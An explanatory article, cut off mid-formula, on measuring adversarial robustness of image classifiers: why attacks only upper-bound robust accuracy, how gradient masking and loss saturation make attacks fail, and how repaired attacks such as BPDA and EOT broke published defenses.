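# Attack failure as a one-sided error in measured robust accuracy

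## What robust accuracy is and why an attack can only bound it from above

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "truck". Its clean accuracy is the share of labelled test images it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly both as they are and after any alteration within a stated limit. Researchers usually estimate robust accuracy by attacking the model. They search for alterations that make it fail and count the images for which they find none. Because the search can miss alterations that would work, the estimate can be too high but not too low.

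*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported that an imperceptible, non-random change to a test image could arbitrarily change a network's prediction, and named such altered images adversarial examples. Networks without special defences remain highly vulnerable to them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a standard network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes.

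### The threat model

"However somebody alters them" means nothing until someone fixes the limit, and the threat model is the statement that fixes it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal here is any wrong label at all. (A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label.) The capability is a budget, written ε. For images the usual rule is that no pixel value may move by more than ε, which confines the attacker to a small box around the original image $x$, known as the ε-ball:

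$$B_\varepsilon(x)=\{x'\in[0,1]^d : \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ measures the largest change to any single pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has $d = 32\times32\times3 = 3072$ such values, and the usual limit is ε = 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale of 255. An adversarial example is any point in the ball that the model mislabels. An image that the model mislabels without any change also counts as a failure, since the original image is in the ball.

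A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, because a defense that depends on the attacker's ignorance is poor, and because resistance to white-box attack implies resistance to black-box attack but not the reverse. But the attacker's knowledge doesn't affect true robust accuracy, which depends on whether the ball around each input contains a point the model mislabels. Knowledge only affects how well an attacker can search for such a point.

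### Projected gradient descent

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the model's loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, a number that grows as the network with weights $\theta$ gives less probability to the correct label $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

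The attack starts at a point in the ball, often chosen at random. For each pixel value, it works out whether raising or lowering the value would increase the loss, then moves the value a small step α in that direction. If the resulting image is outside the ball, the projection Π moves it to the nearest point inside. The attack repeats these steps tens or hundreds of times, and may then start again from another random point.

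Mądry and colleagues restarted this search 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses bunched tightly, with no outliers. They reasonably took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better, but conceded that it does not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

### True and empirical robust accuracy

Take $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, a deterministic classifier $f$, and an attack $A$ that returns some point $A(x_i)$ of the ball around each image. For each image, set

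- $r_i = 1$ if $f(x')=y_i$ for every $x'$ in $B_\varepsilon(x_i)$, and 0 otherwise;
- $a_i = 1$ if $f(x_i)=y_i$ and $f(A(x_i))=y_i$, and 0 otherwise.

True robust accuracy is the average of the $r_i$, $R=\frac1n\sum_i r_i$. Experiments measure only empirical robust accuracy, the average of the $a_i$, $R_A=\frac1n\sum_i a_i$.

If $r_i=1$, the model is right everywhere in the ball, including at $x_i$ and $A(x_i)$, so $a_i=1$. Hence $r_i\le a_i$ for every image, and averaging over the images gives $R\le R_A$. The difference $R_A-R$ is the attack gap, the share of images that some allowed change would make the model misclassify but for which the attack found no such change.

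Anyone can check a successful attack by subtracting the original image, confirming that no value moved by more than ε, and running the model once to read the label. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which deals with attacks on text, calls such a checkable example a witness. A failed attack produces nothing comparable, and the paper recommends reporting it together with the search procedure and not as evidence of robustness. With ε = 8/255, each of the 3072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can take about 17 settings, which makes roughly $10^{3780}$ allowed images. A PGD run of 100 steps with 20 restarts visits 2,000 of them. The gradient guides the search to far better candidates than random sampling would, but if they all fail, the run still establishes nothing about the other images.

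Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) gave an early formal statement of this in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They define the true adversarial risk as the expected loss at the worst point of each ball. Nobody can compute that point, so an evaluation uses the point the attack returns instead. The result is a surrogate that they describe as "biased downwards" from the true risk. They call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the true risk is $1-R$ and the surrogate is $1-R_A$, so obscurity equals the attack gap (leaving aside the finite test sample).

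Experiments by Uesato and colleagues show how large the attack gap can be. One defense passed each image through a denoising network before classifying it. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with ε = 2/255, it kept 75% accuracy against adversarial images that the testers had built against the undefended classifier. When Uesato and colleagues ran PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. The model and its $R$ were the same in both tests, so all 75 points were attack gap. The result was very different for a network trained on adversarial examples with Mądry's method. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, and a second search, which estimates slopes from random trial steps instead of using gradients, succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues rightly call this "far from conclusive", because a stronger attack $A'$ can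 show that the gap of $A$ is at least $R_A-R_{A'}$, but no attack can give an upper bound on the gap. That requires a lower bound on $R$, such as certified accuracy, the share of images with a proof that no allowed change causes a misclassification.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide the error further, into three components. The first comes from using the ε-ball in place of all the images a person would find indistinguishable from the original. This is an objection to the threat model, and it remains even if $R$ is known exactly. The other two components make up the attack gap. The search maximizes a smooth loss instead of looking directly for a wrong label, and it maximizes that loss imperfectly. Even a perfect search for the highest loss can miss a wrong label. Xia and colleagues construct a three-class example in which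 the point of highest loss in the ball still gets the correct label, although other points in the ball are mislabelled.

### Which way the bound points

The same experiment yields an upper or a lower bound depending on the quantity reported, which causes a fair amount of confusion.

| Quantity reported | What a valid attack gives | What a guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, $R$ | Upper bound | Lower bound |
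| Error under attack, $1-R$ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| Smallest change that breaks an image | Upper bound | Lower bound |

In every row the attack makes the model look at least as good as it is. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) covers the third row. CLEVER is a score that estimates a lower bound on the smallest harmful change to an image from gradients sampled near it. The score is not a guarantee, because "an estimate of a bound is not a bound," as Goodfellow writes. His counterexample puts a rounding step in front of a fragile network. This makes almost all the sampled gradients zero, a case of gradient masking, so the network gets a high CLEVER score although it is as fragile as before.

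### Ten images and two attacks

Suppose a test set has ten images. The model mislabels image 10 even without an attack. Images 1 to 4 are truly robust, and images 5 to 9 each have an adversarial example in the ball. Attack A finds the adversarial examples for images 5, 6 and 7, and attack B finds those for images 7 and 8.

| | 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
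| No attack | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | 90% |
| Attack A | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | 60% |
| Attack B | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | 70% |
| A and B pooled | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | 50% |
| Truth | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 40% |

Averaging the two attacks' robust accuracies, which gives 65%, is the worst way to combine them, because adding a third attack that never succeeds would raise the average to 73% with the model unchanged. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, objects to this way of scoring in a published test suite. Reporting the stronger attack's figure, 60%, is better, but it ignores the checkable adversarial example that attack B found for image 8. Pooling the attacks includes that example by counting an image as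 robust only if it survives every attack, and then averaging over the images.

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, a report on an addition to a software library of attacks, calls the pooled procedure attack bundling. Writing $a_i^{(k)}$ for the result of attack $k$ on image $i$, the order is

$$R\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_i\min_k a_i^{(k)}\;\le\;\min_k\frac1n\sum_i a_i^{(k)}$$

The middle term is the pooled figure, and the right-hand term is the figure for the best single attack. The two can differ greatly. Goodfellow imagines $n$ images and $n$ attacks, each of which breaks one image and no other. Each attack alone gives an error of $1/n$, which is close to zero for large $n$, while the pooled error is 100%. Real attacks overlap much more, and Carlini and colleagues, who also recommend scoring image by image, remark that the strongest attack's figure is often very close to the pooled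 one. Still, pooling requires no further attack runs and can never loosen the bound. Restarting PGD from several random points and counting an image as broken if any restart succeeds is a form of pooling.

Image 9 accounts for the attack gap that remains after pooling, and it can't be detected from the first four rows of the table. Jung and Szyller (2026) argue in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single adversarial example cannot falsify an empirical robustness claim, because the reported figure already allows for some failures. That is true of a figure that only describes the results of one attack. But if someone reads the pooled 50% as the value of $R$ on these ten images, a single adversarial example for image 9 refutes it.

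Subtracting an attack's success rate from 100% doesn't always give robust accuracy, because the two may be computed over different sets of images. Jung and Szyller compute attack success over the images that the model classified correctly at the start, and robust accuracy over the full test set. Attack A therefore has a success rate of 3 in 9, or 33%, but the robust accuracy is 60%, not 67%. Other authors divide by the whole test set and count the clean error as a success, which makes the success rate 40%.

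### When the inequality can fail

The proof assumes that every $A(x_i)$ lies in the ball, that the scoring is correct, and that $f$ gives the same answer each time. If any of these assumptions fails, the measured figure can drop below $R$.

Suppose a bug lets attack A move pixels by 9/255, and images 2 and 3 are misclassified at that distance. The pooled score is then 30%, below the true 40%. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack stay within the threat model the defense declared. Breaking the defense some other way may be useful research, but it does not refute the original claim. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines success by two conditions, a wrong label and a change no larger than ε.

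Scoring errors can have the same effect. A script that numbers the classes differently from the model will count correct answers as failures. Saving the altered images and rechecking them with separate code catches both this error and oversized changes. Many software faults instead weaken the attack, which leaves the inequality true but widens the gap. Cinà and colleagues compared implementations of APGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size, by how closely each one tracked the best pooled result on CIFAR-10. One library's version scored 90.9% and another's 26%.

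Randomized models are harder to evaluate. Some defenses add fresh noise to every input, so the same image can get the right label on one try and a wrong one on the next. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that if the model is right with probability $p$ on each independent try, it is right on all $N$ tries with probability $p^N$. For $p=0.95$ and $N=20$ that is 36%, so an "attack" that submitted the unaltered image twenty times would record a success about 64% of the time.

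Whether such a success is genuine depends on the threat model. If a real attacker can resubmit at will and needs to get through only once, the success is genuine, and $R$ should be defined to include it. Otherwise, the usual remedy is to define the model's answer over many draws. For example, *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) counts an attack as successful only if the altered input fools the model in the majority of runs. Either definition works, provided $R$ and $R_A$ use the same one.

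Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, re-evaluated a defense that uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to clean each input before classification. An earlier attack, DiffAttack, had reportedly cut the defense's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.88%. Du and colleagues reran that attack, saved the altered images and tested them again with fresh noise. Accuracy was 55.49% with one draw per image and 61.57% with 50 draws combined, so some of the original successes probably depended on lucky draws of the noise, though differences in the test images may account for part of the change. When they attacked the defense with exact gradients instead of DiffAttack's approximate ones, accuracy over 50 draws fell to 42.75%. The published 46.88% overstated DiffAttack's success, but it was still too high as an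 estimate of the defense's true robust accuracy.

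## How attacks fail on models that are not robust

An attack gap occurs when the ball contains a harmful change that the search misses. Standard attacks follow the loss gradient, so a search can fail because the gradient doesn't point in a useful direction or because the attack program uses a good gradient poorly. Researchers call the first case gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but the gradient doesn't help the attacker find them.

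Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows directly from a defense's design. Obfuscated gradients come in three kinds, each with its own remedy. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. Stochastic gradients change at random each time the model runs. Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control as they pass back through a very deep computation.

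### Shattered gradients and backward-pass approximation

Many defenses put a preprocessing step $g$ in front of a classifier $f$, so the model computes $f(g(x))$. If $g$ involves rounding, as JPEG compression does, its output stays constant over small ranges of the input and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. PGD then either stops with an error or computes a zero gradient and does not move, and the tester records the image as robust.

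Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) avoids this problem. A preprocessor has to leave ordinary images nearly unchanged, or the classifier would no longer label them correctly. If $g(x)\approx x$, the derivative of $g$ is roughly that of the identity function, which is 1. One step of the attack works as follows.

1. Pass the current image $\hat x$ through the real preprocessor, and pass the result $g(\hat x)$ through the classifier to get the loss.
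2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's input, at the point $g(\hat x)$.
3. Use that gradient as if it were the gradient with respect to the original image. With $u=g(\hat x)$ and $L$ for the loss, this means taking $\partial L/\partial\hat x\approx\partial L/\partial u$.
4. Move $\hat x$ by an ordinary PGD step, project it back into the ball, and start again.

The same trick works on any layer without a useful gradient, if the attacker can find a smooth function close to it. The smooth function must replace the layer only on the backward pass, because replacing it on the forward pass too makes the attack optimize against a different model. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the layer on both passes was completely ineffective against one defense and many times less effective than BPDA against another. BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, so it usually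 needs more steps than plain PGD.

Thermometer encoding, one of the defenses Athalye and colleagues tested, turns each pixel value into a string of on-off digits. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The defense's designers wrote an attack for these discrete codes, and accuracy under it was 50% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with BPDA, which kept the real encoding on the forward pass and replaced each on-off jump with a ramp on the backward pass. When the designers combined the encoding with adversarial training, accuracy was 80% under their own attack and 30% under BPDA. The 30% is lower than the 47% that Mądry's adversarial training achieves without any encoding, probably because the network had trained against the designers' weaker attack.

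The designers' results already suggested that the white-box attack was failing, since an attacker with full access to the model should never do worse than one with none. The white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples built on a different model and copied over had cut it to 67%.

### Stochastic gradients and expectation over transformation

A randomized defense has a different gradient on every run. An attacker who computes one gradient and follows it is attacking a version of the model that will not exist at the next step. Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average model instead. If the defense applies a random transformation $t$ to its input, the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate from $k$ draws:

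$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\,f(t(x))=\mathbb{E}_t\,\nabla_x f(t(x))\approx\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_j(x))$$

At each PGD step, the attacker draws $k$ fresh transformations, computes a gradient under each, averages the gradients and moves in the resulting direction. The random part of this estimate shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt k$, while the part common to all the draws remains.

Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off neurons in every layer. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step, computed from one random draw of neurons. Athalye and colleagues used ten draws per step and reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. Accuracy was still below 10% when they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong on all ten runs, so lucky draws cannot explain the result.

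Another defense randomly resizes and pads each ImageNet photograph. Its designers attacked it using a small fixed set of resizing patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". EOT, using new patterns at every step, reduced accuracy to 0.0%, again under the ten-out-of-ten rule. The earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed set of patterns.

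Attacks on some defenses need both EOT and BPDA. Image quilting, for example, rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean pictures, a process that is random and has no derivative. The best of a group of such input transformations had kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet, but EOT combined with BPDA reduced accuracy to 0% for the whole group.

### Very deep computations and purifiers

A purifier is meant to remove an attacker's changes by moving the image towards the kind of image it was trained on. It often does this in many rounds of neural-network computation, each starting from the output of the previous one. Unrolled, these rounds form an extremely deep network, in which gradients tend to vanish or explode.

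Athalye and colleagues propose reparameterization as a remedy. The attacker writes the image as $x=h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and produces only images that the purifier leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z))=h(z)$. The attacker can then omit the purifier from the calculation and search over $z$ with ordinary gradients through $f(h(z))$.

Defense-GAN replaces each handwritten digit with the nearest image that a generator network can produce. Adversarial examples exist among the generator's own outputs, and a perfect purifier would let them through. The real purifier finds the nearest image only approximately, and its errors changed these examples enough to make the attack fail. A separate BPDA attack succeeded on 45% of images. The remaining 55% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and since the principle behind the defense had already failed, there is little reason to read it as true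 robustness. PixelDefend, a purifier for colour images, was easier to break. BPDA with the identity function reduced its robust accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

The identity shortcut has since become less dependable. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that blurring and JPEG compression change clean images little, but diffusion purifiers change them substantially, so the approximate gradient no longer matches what the purifier does. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack that took its gradients from a substitute network left a diffusion purifier with 69% accuracy, which was higher than its accuracy with no attack. Random noise worked about as well as the attack. A second experiment used a purifier with nine diffusion steps, few enough to compute the gradient through the whole defense, and 100 PGD iterations left 14.1% accuracy. Better gradients do not explain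 all of that drop, because this purifier was weaker and its random output sometimes makes the model misclassify an image it otherwise gets right.

These mistakes are tempting because strong attacks take a lot of computation. The successful nine-step attack took two high-end graphics processors two days. *ADBM* (2024) finds a shortcut in each published attack on DiffPure, a well-known diffusion purifier. DiffPure's designers used an approximate gradient that later work found to be flawed. A surrogate attack also failed to compute the full gradient. An attack that did compute it used too few steps or too few random draws. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise attributes the difficulty of these evaluations to the combination of internal randomness and gradients that take a lot of computation.

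### Saturation of the cross-entropy loss

Gradients can also disappear through rounding in the computer's arithmetic, in a model with no odd components at all. The usual loss for PGD is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The model gets its probabilities from its raw class scores, the logits $z_i$, by the softmax formula $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient:

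$$\nabla_x(-\log p_y)=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i\;-\;(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y$$

A step along this gradient lowers the correct logit and raises the others. When the model is almost certain of the correct label, $1-p_y$ and all the other $p_i$ are close to zero. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient does no harm unless it is rounded to zero. Computers usually store these numbers in single precision, which rounds $1-2\times10^{-9}$ to 1 and anything smaller than about $10^{-45}$ to zero.

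Suppose a model with three classes gives an image the logits (5, 3, 1), with the correct class first. Multiplying all the model's logits by a positive constant doesn't change their ranking, so the model makes the same decision on this image and every other.

| Logits | $1-p_y$ as computed | Runner-up's $p_i$ as computed | What the gradient still contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1) | 0.13 | 0.12 | Both terms |
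| (50, 30, 10) | 0 | $2\times10^{-9}$ | Only the term that raises the rivals |
| (500, 300, 100) | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

In the last row, the runner-up's true probability is about $10^{-87}$, which the computer stores as zero, so PGD cannot move. In the middle row, the attack has lost the half of its information that concerns the correct class, but a check for zero gradients would miss this because the gradient is not zero.

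Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images at ε = 0.031, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the logits gave a much more accurate measurement, although the true robust accuracy was the same in all four runs.

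In their larger tests, the model had 81.30% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 79.67% under a self-tuning version of PGD that used cross-entropy and 40.22% under an ensemble of four attacks, so the cross-entropy result was at least 39 points too high as a measure of robust accuracy. The model's designers had reported 43.17%. In this case, a later tester who ran a standard attack would have got a far less accurate estimate than the designers, who had an interest in a high one.

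The attacker can avoid saturation by computing the loss from the logits directly. The Carlini-Wagner loss, $-z_y+\max_{i\neq y}z_i$, is positive exactly when some wrong class outscores the right one. Extreme rescaling of the logits could still interfere with this loss, so Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which does not change when the logits are rescaled.

### Masking that nobody designed

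Training can produce masking even in a network with no unusual components. Adversarial training needs a new attack on every batch of images, and multi-step attacks take a lot of computation, so some researchers trained against an attack that takes one large gradient step. The training loss can then become small either because the network becomes robust or because its loss surface curves near each training image so that the single step lands where the loss is low.

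Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that an ImageNet network trained on single-step adversarial examples had learned to weaken the single-step attack instead of becoming robust. Its error rate was 22.0% on clean images and only 26.6% under that attack at ε = 16/256. When they moved each image a small random distance before computing the gradient, the error rate rose to 64.8%. Adversarial examples made on an undefended network were also more effective than the white-box single-step attack, with an error rate of 36.3%.

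The network's gradients were larger on average than those of an ordinary network (0.17 against 0.10), so the problem was their direction rather than their size. An attack with two gradient steps produced 58.3% error, less than the random step followed by one gradient step, so at the image itself the gradient was less useful to the attack than a random step.

At test time, PGD can get around this kind of masking by starting from a random point and taking many small steps. Training against the randomized single-step attack does not prevent the masking. Tramèr and colleagues trained a small handwritten-digit network this way, and it reached over 90% accuracy against that attack but 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD.

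Multi-step training can go wrong too. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, adds a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on a clean image and on an altered one, with a weight β. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, with identical settings and different random seeds. Some runs came out normal and others masked:

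| Run | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack (uses no gradients) | Four-attack ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

Comparing clean accuracy and PGD accuracy is a normal way to choose between training runs. Here the masked network scores higher on both, but its robust accuracy is at most about 10%, roughly half of the other network's accuracy under the ensemble.

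Li and colleagues counted how often this happens, calling a run unstable if accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. With β = 1, all ten runs were unstable at every batch size and learning rate they tried. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, seven of ten were unstable at a batch size of 256 and none at 512. With β = 6, at most one in ten was unstable. Some masked networks recovered on their own later in training, so the same run can be masked at one checkpoint and normal at another. The remedies are a larger β or batch, a lower learning rate, or noise added to the training images when a diagnostic shows a problem. A tester who receives a finished model can't use any of these, and needs a gradient-free attack.

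Gradient masking can occur even in networks with no defense. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is easy, and the networks became extremely confident. On one dataset, a standard 20-layer network had a gradient of exactly zero at the first PGD step for all 1,000 bubbles tested, 500 filled and 500 empty.

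The cause was saturation. For one test image the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, which makes the probability of the wrong class about $3\times10^{-43}$, and the computer rounded it to zero. A similar image with logits 18.5 and −18.1 still had a gradient. When Mahmood and colleagues switched from cross-entropy to a plain difference of logits, the attack worked again. They ran both versions on the 20-layer network, trained once on clear bubbles only and once with borderline marks added:

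| Training data and allowed change | Robust accuracy, cross-entropy | Robust accuracy, logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| With borderline marks, 4/255 | 16.8% | 0% |
| With borderline marks, 8/255 | 30.4% | 0% |
| With borderline marks, 16/255 | 64.7% | 0% |
| Clear bubbles only, 8/255 | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles only, 255/255 | 100% | 0% |

Two results in the cross-entropy column show that the attack is failing. In the first three rows, accuracy rises as the attacker gets more freedom, which is impossible for true robust accuracy. In the last row, the attacker may turn any image into any other, yet the attack never succeeds. In the fourth row, the masked attack and the working one both give 100%, so masking had not visibly inflated the figure at that budget. Masking makes a measured accuracy unreliable, but the figure may still be close to the true value.

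### Warning signs

Results like these are impossible or very unlikely if the attack is working, and Athalye and colleagues give five of them as signs of masked gradients:

- a one-step attack beats a many-step attack;
- a black-box attack beats a white-box attack;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack does not;
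- a larger ε does not lead to more successes.

The black-box comparison is probably the most popular, because the tester only has to run one extra attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applies it to kernel machines, which classify an input by comparing it with stored training examples. The gradient-free attack was weaker than PGD on every type of model but one, and that one showed masking. The weaker results don't confirm that the other models have no masking, as the paper claims, because the gradient-free attack estimated each gradient from only 16 or 32 random samples, for images with hundreds of pixels. An attack that weak could also do worse than PGD on a masked model.

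### Failures of the search itself

Even with usable gradients, the result depends on the attack's implementation and settings, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes robustness evaluations as particularly sensitive to both. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) sorted the known problems into six types and wrote an automatic check for each. Two concern masked gradients, and the other four concern the search for adversarial examples.

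| Failure | The indicator is raised when | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Stochastic or noisy gradients | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | EOT |
| Implementation error | The final image fails, although an earlier one in the same run had succeeded | Return the best image found |
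| Unfinished search | The last 10 steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a better step size |
| Attack that ignores part of the defense | The image fools the stand-in model but not the real one | Include every component in the attack |
| Flat region | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss |

The most surprising failure is an implementation error. PGD can reach an adversarial example during a run and then move away from it. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last image of the run, even when an earlier image was adversarial and the last was not.

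Running too few steps is a more familiar mistake. Pintor and colleagues point to two published defenses whose designers tested them with 7 and 10 steps of PGD. But more steps don't always help. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, on well-known adversarially trained models. The loss tended to level off early, at a lower value than a self-adjusting step size could reach. No single step size was best for all models. On some masked models the largest step, 2ε, worked best, because PGD then jumps around the ball almost at random and hardly depends on the gradient.

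The choice of loss can matter more than the step size. Croce and Hein attacked 43 models with the same optimizer and step size, changing only the loss. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the Carlini-Wagner loss. One reason is that cross-entropy measures confidence in the correct class, and an attack can lower that confidence without another class overtaking the correct one.

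*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes a weakness of the Carlini-Wagner loss. The loss is a difference of two terms, and if the gradient of one is much larger than that of the other, it dominates the combined gradient and may point the attack in the wrong direction. The paper proposes attacking the two terms separately, in alternation and with restarts, and using the full loss only in the later steps. A large difference between the results of this attack and PGD indicates that a model has this problem.

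Attacks often ignore a component of a defense when that component has no derivative. Researchers testing their own defense based on JPEG compression, for example, attacked the network without the compression and then fed the resulting images to the full defense. The denoiser that Uesato and colleagues broke had seemed more robust than it was because earlier attacks had left it out in the same way.

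### What the repairs did to seven defenses

Pintor and colleagues tested their indicators on seven published defenses, using 100 test images for each. For every defense, they repeated the original attack, noted which indicators it triggered, fixed the attack accordingly and ran it again.

| Defense | Problems flagged in the original attack | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, repaired attack |
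|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Zero gradients, flat region | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Noisy gradients, discarded successes, unfinished search, flat region | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Noisy gradients, discarded successes, unfinished search | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Unfinished search, flat region | 48% | 0% |
| Adversarial-example detector | Unfinished search, flat region | 77% | 1% |
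| JPEG compression | No gradient, compression left out | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Unfinished search, flat region | 75% | 3% |

Defensive distillation trains a network to make such extremely confident predictions that its last layer saturates. Taking the gradient from the logits fixed the attack. For the ensemble, the only change needed was to run 100 PGD steps instead of 10. The original attack on the detector multiplied its step size by a very small gradient, so it barely moved the input. The corrected attack restored the usual scaling of the gradient and doubled the number of steps.

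k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, which makes the loss surface extremely jagged. It involves no randomness, but averaging still helps. Pintor and colleagues averaged over 2,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, which smooths the surface enough to follow. Croce and Hein reached nearly the same place by another route. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, left 8.0% on 500 images once they allowed it 10,000 queries and ten restarts. That two such different attacks agree makes it fairly likely that the defense offers little or nothing.

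With 100 images, each of these percentages could be off by several points, but the drops are much larger than that. The choice of defenses is a bigger limitation. Pintor and colleagues picked ones whose original evaluations they knew to be wrong, so the experiment shows that the indicators detect known mistakes when used by people who already know how to fix them. It gives little evidence of how often evaluations go wrong in general. They also included two sound evaluations as controls, an undefended network with 0% robust accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 48%, and neither triggered an indicator.

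The same experiment shows the risk of relying on any one attack. Self-tuning PGD with cross-entropy loss gave a robust accuracy of 99% for distillation and 3% for the detector, while the same attack with the DLR loss gave 0% and 68%.

### Why silent indicators do not clear an attack

Each indicator detects one particular way an attack can fail, so an attack can fail in some other way without triggering any of them. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their checks to software testing, which can remove known bugs but cannot show that none are left. In their results, the repaired attack on defensive distillation triggered no indicator and left 1% accuracy, but PGD with the DLR loss had already reached 0%, so the repaired attack missed an adversarial example for one image in a hundred.

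Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a larger one. They noticed that researchers had begun to treat the five warning signs as a test that a defense could pass, although Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that the signs might not cover every case. Their counterexample is parametric noise injection, a defense that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 2/255, an adversarially trained network without the noise kept 65.4% accuracy under PGD. With the noise, it kept 70.3% under PGD but 62.7% under PGD with EOT. At ε = 4/255 the three figures were 50.9%, 60.6% and 44.5%. The apparent gain came entirely from masking, and the noise left the network slightly weaker. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist, but concede that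 some masking may still escape it.

Some blind spots follow from the way the checks work. The unfinished-search indicator asks whether the loss is still improving, so a search that has settled at a poor value looks finished. Li and colleagues use a measure called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, to detect masking in TRADES:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k)=\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\big\langle x'-x^k,\;\nabla_x\ell(x^k)\big\rangle$$

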